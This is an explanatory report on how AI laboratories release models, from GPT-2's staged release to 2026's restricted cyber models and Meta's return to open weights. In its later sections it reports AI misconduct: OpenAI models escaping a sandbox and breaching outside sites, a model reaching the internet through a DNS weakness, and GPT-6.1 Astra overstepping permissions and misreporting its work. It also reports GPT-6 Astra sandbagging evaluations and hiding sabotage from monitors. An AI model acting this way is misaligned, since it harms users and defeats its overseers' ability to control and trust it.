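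Other models serve different aims. *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss project, trained a 70-billion-weight model on text in 1,811 languages, using a method that stops the model from reciting its training data word for word. None of these projects discloses everything. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of pretraining disclosures in 41 model releases, gave Apertus, OLMo, Stanford's Marin and earlier K2 models 15 to 17 points out of 24.

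K2-Horizon is also quite capable. Its largest model beat four open-weight rivals, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on a test of using software tools, though it did worse on expert-level science. By December, newer models had overtaken several of those in the comparison. But a university trained K2-Horizon, so the divide in computing power is partly between rich and poor institutions, not just between companies and universities.

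### Benchmarks, audits and theory

Companies still measure their models with tests that outsiders wrote. Researchers at Princeton led the work on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Writing a good test depends more on expertise than on hardware. Auditing a closed model is harder, because an outsider sees only its answers unless the company grants more access.

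Theory needs even less hardware, and it can change how everyone trains models. Laboratories used to teach assistants people's preferences in two steps. They trained a second model to score answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the assistant's scores without letting it drift too far from its starting point. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford used the fact that the ideal result of the second step has an exact formula, which they rearranged to give the score:

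r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

Here r is the score of answer y to prompt x. The trained model gives that answer with probability π and the original model with probability π₀, while β sets the penalty for drifting from the original. The term c depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when people compare two answers to the same prompt. The trained model can therefore learn directly from their choices, without a separately trained scoring model. Meta used this method, direct preference optimization, for Llama 3, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes a checkpoint from that stage of training.

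### Checking what companies' models discover

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a 166-page proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very hard to gain any human understanding from the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Maynard and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed a statement criticising the AI companies' "misaligned goals".

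OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the written paper, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But people who read the paper to learn why the result is true were studying an argument that the computer had not checked.

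Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was easier to verify. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, found it with Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. That is too much code for anyone to read, but reviewers only needed to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the code assumed nothing improper, then let the computer check the steps. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, as it reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein then confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version.

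Because Anthropic published checkable code, outsiders did not have to trust the company and could do in a day what might otherwise have taken years. The code did not explain the proof, and that explanatory work still falls largely to academics. OpenAI set out terms for such work on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The company asked outside experts how to handle each of three new results. In one, its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow some computations must be. OpenAI published the raw output and asked for an explanation from a group that includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis.

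Members of these groups work unpaid and sign no confidentiality agreements, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*. They also trace the earlier work that the models relied on. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI will claim no academic credit for the discoveries, while the experts will get credit for their explanations. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have promised $15 million in money and resources to help researchers study such results.

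These terms are a real improvement on posting 722 manuscripts at once, as OpenAI did on October 6. Some of those papers have since needed corrections or been withdrawn, and one journal editor said a paper would have gone "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). But academics still have no say over which problems the company works on or how fast. OpenAI told its own advisory group, which the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts, that pace was outside the group's remit. The Association for Human Mathematics has urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports. A boycott would probably not slow OpenAI down, and it would leave more results unexplained. The critics' stronger objection is that professors are explaining a wealthy company's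 results without pay.

### Who deserves the credit?

A computer check can establish that a theorem is true, but not whether it is new or whose ideas it uses. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had only found existing solutions, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*.

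Later disputes have been more serious. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves. They allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

Anthropic faces a similar complaint in biology. In September 2026 it said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.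 Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Both groups may well have found the enzymes independently, since they were looking for similar things. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's answer, and academics who discuss unpublished work with a chatbot may now be using a competitor's product. Companies could reduce the suspicion by publishing the agents' full logs, including every instruction from staff. Researchers can protect themselves by depositing a dated copy of their findings before asking a model for help.

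## How can a laboratory release a model in steps?

A laboratory can release a model in steps by publishing a small version before a large one, admitting some customers before others, or offering the public a version that refuses the most dangerous tasks. OpenAI tried staging a release by size in 2019. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly staged their releases by customer, and both also had models that no customer could use.

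### GPT-2 as an experiment

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of the four sizes it had trained. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. In May it said it would publish the larger versions one at a time, which it called staged release, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

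| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on social effects and a model-sharing agreement that others could reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI wanted to learn from each version before deciding about the next, and to give other people time to prepare. Four outside research groups could study the larger versions early, either under a non-commercial agreement or through an interface that returned samples of text.

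Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed articles written by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, let it write the rest and picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' articles credible about 75% of the time, close to the score for real articles. Kreps and McCain then repeated the study without choosing results by hand, since a spammer producing thousands of articles could not choose them by hand. On a ten-point credibility scale, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

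OpenAI gave the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the largest. This reasoning compares each version only with the one before it, so a laboratory could justify every step as small and still end up publishing a model it would have refused to publish at the start.

Detecting machine-written text was difficult. OpenAI's simple detector identified 88% of texts correctly when they came from the smallest version of GPT-2, but only 74% when they came from the largest. The detector it published in November reached about 95%. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that such a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 genuine ones, so about five out of six articles it flags will be genuine. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to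 be at least 99.9% accurate. Users could also make GPT-2's text harder to detect by training the model further. OpenAI tested another detector, which used GPT-2 itself to measure how probable a text was, and it was right 83% to 85% of the time. When the researchers trained the model that generated the text further, using Amazon reviews, but left the detector unchanged, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

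Further training also made the model more useful to extremists. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained separate copies on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and each copy then produced propaganda that matched the ideology of the writing it was trained on.

OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse of the versions it had already published. Its staff watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but those people seemed to have little technical skill, and the staff saw no sign that anyone was building such a tool. This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, but much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who had the most resources to misuse the model and whom OpenAI admitted it could not easily observe.

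### What the delay achieved

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group from Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown group, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were best at detecting their own text. OpenAI's results partly contradict him. A detector based on RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text, beat one of similar capacity based on GPT-2. Researchers did need samples of GPT-2's writing to train a detector, and those from the larger versions were the most useful. But OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in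 May, so it could help people build detectors without releasing the model itself.

The argument that others could replicate the model is harder to answer. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had done little good for GPT-2 because others could copy it so easily, though it might set a useful precedent. By November other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing its schedule mainly to give the field a full test case. The delay probably protected few people from GPT-2, but it influenced other developers for a while. Ai2 adopted a staged release for its text generator, Grover, and Hugging Face held back some of its models.

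OpenAI chose its own research partners, which could discourage criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends outside audits during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access. If the developer decided, auditors might worry about losing access for publishing unflattering results.

### From downloads to structured access

A developer that publishes weights in stages can stop before the next stage, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-3 by keeping the weights private and offering the model through an API. Access began in June 2020 and was at first limited to people whose applications OpenAI had approved.

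Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe studied the dangers of publishing AI research, and Shevlane later popularised the term "structured access" for arrangements of this kind. People can use a model only under conditions the developer can enforce. Every API request comes from an account. The developer's software can record the request, check it for signs of misuse and count it against a limit before passing it to the model. It can also check the answer before sending it back. If a customer turns out to be committing fraud, the developer can close the account.

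Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that somebody would eventually build an easy public API for producing text in bulk that would help people who lacked the skill to run a model themselves. OpenAI began selling access to such an API the following year. An API makes misuse easier for unskilled people, but it also gives the developer a chance to notice people who misuse the model.

Customers can evade a developer's controls by sharing passwords, disguising a harmful request as a harmless one or splitting it among several accounts. They can also learn things the developer has not disclosed. For example, the research group EleutherAI worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API by running standard tests on them.

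Honest researchers lose more when they can use a model only through an API. They cannot look inside the model, and they cannot search the training data for the source of a bias. If the developer updates the model halfway through a study, the results before and after may not be comparable. Critics of the developer must also follow its terms of use. The developer can avoid some of these losses without publishing the weights, by letting customers train the model further through the API or by giving selected researchers deeper access.

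### The range of options

Irene Solaiman led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples, by first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and perhaps no announcement | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
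| Staged | More of the model over time | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | A website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | A connection for their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Giving outsiders more access to a model makes it easier for them to audit and harder for its developer to control. Solaiman also considers the concentration of power. When a company keeps a model closed, its staff decide which uses are acceptable for people in countries and cultures they may know little about.

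The six levels do not quite form a single scale. "Staged" describes a release schedule, and GPT-2 became downloadable through one. Developers also decide separately who gets access. They can restrict an API to approved customers fairly reliably, but restrictions on downloads tend to fail because one approved person can pass on a copy. Stability AI planned to let people try its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the online version appeared.

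Solaiman found that developers had become less open after GPT-2, and that large companies were the most likely to keep their strongest models closed. The leading American laboratories still keep theirs closed, but in 2026 they also began to give different customers different levels of access to the same model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of them too.

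Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme described in *Project Glasswing*. The programme's eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Beyond the credits, participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

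Some people suspected a publicity stunt, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users compared the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. The restriction did advertise the model, but the two cases differ. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about fake text, which nobody could patch, so a delay mostly gave people time to become more suspicious of what they read. Software companies can fix the flaws that Mythos Preview finds, and each fix protects users from attackers using any model. The partners could also check Anthropic's claims against their own code.

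A head start helps only the organizations that receive it, and Anthropic chose them itself. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell its models through their cloud services. It makes sense to begin with companies whose software runs on billions of devices, but many hospitals, water companies and small software firms had to wait for others to find and repair the flaws in the products they used. A neutral board like the one proposed in 2021 might have given more organizations access, though probably more slowly, and each additional participant would have made theft or misuse more likely.

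In April Anthropic considered no existing safeguard strong enough for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that nine weeks later, on June 9, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model comparable to Mythos, to everyone. Like its successor Fable 5.2, Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, in its case Claude Opus 4.8. These included requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Anthropic gave existing Mythos users the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed and called this version Claude Mythos 5.

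Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Nine weeks was enough time to fix much software, especially web browsers, which usually update themselves, but not equipment that owners seldom update. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, so people who are slow to install a fix have little protection once a flaw is public.

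Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but an organisation must qualify under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos 5.2, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview, so verification is now a bigger barrier to using Mythos 5.2 than cost.

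Anthropic says Fable 5.2 unnecessarily blocks about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, which helps ordinary biologists and programmers. But a filter can reduce false alarms by becoming either more accurate or more lenient, so outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests get through to judge the change.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, meaning the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company slowed Astra's development to add tests and security, and paused internal work that did not meet its new requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

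OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks later, on September 3, and confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that this was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and API customers were due to get it "in the coming days". Businesses cannot repair much software in a few days, so OpenAI was relying on restrictions within the public version far more than Anthropic had in April.

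Those restrictions also depend more on the model's own refusal than Anthropic's do, which rely on software to recognise a dangerous request and divert it. A well-disguised request could defeat either method. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, the public version of Astra will review code for security problems and write repairs, but it refuses more advanced work such as building a sample attack. Only a small group of trusted testers can use its strongest cyber abilities. Defenders often need a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real, so the restriction hinders them too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk.

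Restricting customers does not help when the model is unreliable. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model wrote better and gave up less easily than GPT-6 Astra. But in tests it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from becoming lazy when a task gets hard.

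Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because some customers might misuse it. OpenAI worried instead that GPT-6.1 might disobey honest customers. Vetting customers would have done little to reduce that risk, because even a trustworthy bank or hospital could be harmed by an agent that exceeded its instructions and then gave a false account of its work.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hoped to build later models on the same base model while it investigated the faults. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The cancellation therefore delayed OpenAI by about six weeks from the planned October launch, at a time when it was competing hard for business customers.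 Accepting a delay under that competition is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying a model that nobody else could match.

Tests before release can still miss problems or give conflicting results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain. Both results may be right, since a model that behaves well in everyday programming can still behave badly when it has an opportunity to misbehave. A laboratory that ran only one of these tests could easily make the wrong decision about the next stage of the release.

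### Models that stay inside the company

Laboratories also use unreleased models, for example to write code, run experiments and test other models. This internal deployment may begin months before a release, or replace one.

Keeping a model internal prevents some harms. Criminals cannot buy access to it, rivals cannot train their own models on its answers, and a faulty agent does not reach millions of customers' files. If testing reveals a problem, the laboratory can withdraw the model without having to move customers to another one.

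But an internal agent can still damage systems outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and leaked 53 of ChatGPT users' images. ITPro notes that most such incidents occurred during OpenAI's own evaluations rather than customer use.

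On September 20 another internal model, which OpenAI was training without internet access, used a weakness in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. It then temporarily halted training and other work with its most powerful models.

OpenAI now isolates such models more strictly, monitors everything they do and requires them to pass an alignment test before staff can use them. In effect, it treats internal use as the first stage of release. But the monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, which has become less dependable. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI has seen this mainly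 in tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but a model that can hide its abilities could pass the tests that a laboratory uses to decide who may have access to it.

Keeping a model secret creates further problems. Spies can still steal its weights, and its developer can still use it to build a more powerful successor. Outside researchers cannot look for faults the company has missed, and defenders elsewhere cannot use the model to fix their software. Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI's incidents support that view.

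Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe whether they are used internally or released, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A lower bar for agents used inside the company would be hard to defend, because internal models may have fewer restrictions and work close to the code and computers used to train their successors. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not say whether its own staff would keep testing the model.

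## Why did Meta release its model weights, stop, and start again?

Meta first released its model weights because they attracted thousands of outside developers and cost it few sales, since it earned its money from advertising. After Llama 4 disappointed those developers in 2025, Meta kept its next model, Muse Spark, closed, citing safety. It began publishing weights again in August 2026, when Chinese models dominated the open-weight market, but it still withholds the weights of its strongest models.

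### From approved researchers to everyone

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence, and Meta reviewed applications case by case. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had them. Within weeks, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops, and a group at Stanford had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. The leak showed how much work outsiders would do on the model without pay.

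Meta published Llama 2 that July and allowed commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, only a handful of Meta's largest rivals, needed separate permission. Meta also barred everyone from using the model's output to improve a competing language model. Joelle Pineau, who then led FAIR, told The Verge in an interview reposted by SoylentNews that these limits balanced the benefits of sharing against the cost to Meta's business. She also said that openness made her researchers think about safety from the start.

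Meta released Llama 3 on similar terms in April 2024. With Llama 3.1 in July, it lifted the ban on using Llama's output to train other models, but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of those models' names. The largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time.

### Why give away an expensive model?

Mark Zuckerberg published his case for open models the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing the weights did not undercut its revenue as it would OpenAI's. He also complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor for AI in the same way.

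Economists would call AI models a complement to Meta's main business. A company gains when things people use alongside its product get cheaper, as a carmaker gains from cheap petrol. If good models cost little, people can make more posts, videos and shopping tools for Facebook and Instagram, and Meta can sell more advertising beside them. Meta had already profited from sharing its server designs, because suppliers standardised on them and prices fell.

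Llama's popularity also saved Meta money, because outside programmers wrote software to run the models faster and on cheaper hardware, and Meta could use that software itself. By March 2025 people had downloaded Llama models a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, though one developer may account for many downloads.

Bong Shomoy's *মার্ক জুকারবার্গ কি ওপেন সোর্স এআই -তে ফ্লপিং ফ্লপ করছে?* recounts that Zuckerberg expected competition to stay so intense that Meta would not give up much of an advantage over the next best model by releasing any one of its own. He also thought open models would be safer, since governments and large institutions with more computing power could use the same models to keep criminals in check. On principle, he argued that openness would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. Fortune (2025) quotes him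 calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

The commercial argument for releasing weights is weakened by the fact that cloud companies can charge customers to run a free model without having paid to train it. Meta could tolerate this while advertising revenue funded the training, but a company that depends on its models for revenue cannot do so for long.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

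Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it was poorly received. The company later admitted that some of its published benchmark scores came from specialised versions it had not released, according to Fortune (2026), and the version people could download did worse. Critics also alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers, which Meta denied. *Life After Llama* recounts that in June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale AI's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to rebuild Meta's AI work.

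Zuckerberg began to hedge that July, writing that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. On an earnings call the same day, he added that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and that publishing those might mainly help competitors. He insisted that his thinking had not really changed, because Meta had always kept some models to itself. There is some support for this, since he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that he was not committed to releasing everything Meta built.

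Competitors had used Llama. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models it had made by training Llama and Qwen on R1's answers. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) lists other laboratories' unauthorised use of Llama's architecture among Meta's reasons for closing its next model.

That model was Muse Spark, which Meta released on April 8, 2026, only in its own products. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Wang gave safety as a reason for withholding the weights. Early in training, the model had set off internal warnings, particularly about biological risks. According to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026), he said at a June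 conference that Meta had many ways to reduce such risks in a product, but that doing so was "much harder" with an open model.

Meta lost some goodwill by closing the model. Many developers had built projects on Llama and now had no successor to move to. According to ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp*, Rob May, who runs the start-up Neurometric, said the AI community had greeted Muse Spark with a "yawn", largely because few people could access it. Meta soon opened its first paid API, with Muse Spark 1.1, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes. That weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, because Meta now sold access to models and free weights could take customers from its API.

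### The Chinese laboratories

While Meta was rebuilding, Chinese companies took over the open-weight market it had led. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights under a permissive licence, and Alibaba regularly released Qwen models in many sizes. Moonshot AI released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025 and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 a year later.

These companies have practical reasons to publish their weights. Graham and Xu write in *Kimi's Tightrope* that Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, but opened the later ones because the first attracted so little interest. Publishing weights also lets people use a model when the company doesn't have enough chips to serve them. When K3 came out, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all, but anyone with enough hardware could soon run the model without Moonshot. Some Western companies that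 would never send private data to a Chinese firm's servers are willing to run a Chinese model on their own hardware.

Publishing a model is more likely to make a laboratory famous than profitable. An analyst at Counterpoint Research told the New York Times that an open model was a powerful way to reach users but "not a complete business model", according to Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*. Moonshot therefore changed its licence for K3 to require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year. Graham and Xu expect Moonshot to ask these companies for a share of the revenue. They call the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

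Moonshot also charges less than the closed laboratories. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges well over twice as much for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic and American officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If they are right, K3 is cheaper partly because Moonshot drew on Anthropic's work.

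OpenAI felt this pressure before Meta returned to open weights. Days after R1 appeared, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That spring the company announced plans for its first open language model since GPT-2, and in July it postponed the release to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model fits on a single data-centre GPU. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a much stronger model, and kept its weights private.

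### Meta's return

On August 10, 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark that can run on a good laptop. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell the model freely, as Hugging Face (2026) noted at the launch. The same day, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would soon resume releasing some open-source models. Meta also said it would release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

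Much of Zuckerberg's essay restates the 2024 argument in grander terms. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would improve. He applies the same reasoning to computer security, and mentions that Hugging Face relied on open models to repair flaws after a security incident. The analogy works less well for biology, where attackers and defenders do not use matching tools, and he concedes that there is little history to go on. Judging whether such releases are dangerous requires evidence about what the models add to an attacker's abilities.

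The essay is also about China. Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world, but opposes banning foreign ones, because that would leave Americans with worse AI. He asks Washington to loosen restrictions on training data. He also defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which would benefit a company whose competitors have better models.

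He had changed his mind about the value of a lead. In 2024 he thought that giving away a model sacrificed little, but in 2026 he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Someone who values both openness and a short lead would publish each model's weights after a delay, which is roughly what Meta did next. On October 15 it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, having already released the newer Muse Spark 1.3 in September and Muse Wonder on October 12. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

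### What it takes to run Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for any one token. In most models of this type, a small part of each layer picks which blocks of weights, called experts, will process the token. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) explains that Muse Spark Open picks 8 of 256 experts in each such layer. If the experts are all the same size, they hold about 799 billion of the parameters, and the model uses the remaining 17 billion for every token.

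The next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights take up this much space:

| Bits per parameter | Calculation | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 816 billion × 2 bytes | 1,632 GB |
| 8 | 816 billion × 1 byte | 816 GB |
| 4 | 816 billion × ½ byte | 408 GB |

Two of Apple's largest Mac Studio computers have 1,024 GB of memory between them. At 8 bits per parameter, the model fits, with about 200 GB left for the computers' other work and for the keys and values that attention stores. At 4 bits it could just about fit on one machine, but compressed formats also store scaling factors that can add about half a bit per parameter, which would take the 4-bit version to 459 GB and leave very little room. Rounding each parameter more coarsely tends to make a model less accurate, though often only slightly at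 8 bits.

The model is fast enough to use because it has few active parameters. With 8-bit weights, the computers must read about 42 GB to produce each token. Meta says each machine's memory runs at 1.2 terabytes a second, so if the two take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. If the model used all 816 billion parameters for each token, they would produce fewer than two a second.

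Kimi K3 is much harder to run, since its 1.56-terabyte download would need four such machines, but it is also the stronger model. It scored 85 on one programming test, against 76.4 for Muse Spark Open, although Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed Muse Spark Open above Z.ai's GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and K3. He estimated that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have beaten the best Western one. By December, Moonshot had released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open among American models.

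### What the licence allows

Companies can use Muse Spark Open for free in their own research and internal software. A business that sells access to it needs a separate agreement with Meta if its revenue exceeds $20 million. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives this limit as revenue over the previous 12 months, but Lambert gives it as revenue in a month. A hosting company with $60 million in annual revenue would need an agreement under the first reading but not the second, while Amazon or Microsoft would need one under either. The limit applies to revenue from the whole business, so a large company selling access would need an agreement even if it earned almost nothing from the model.

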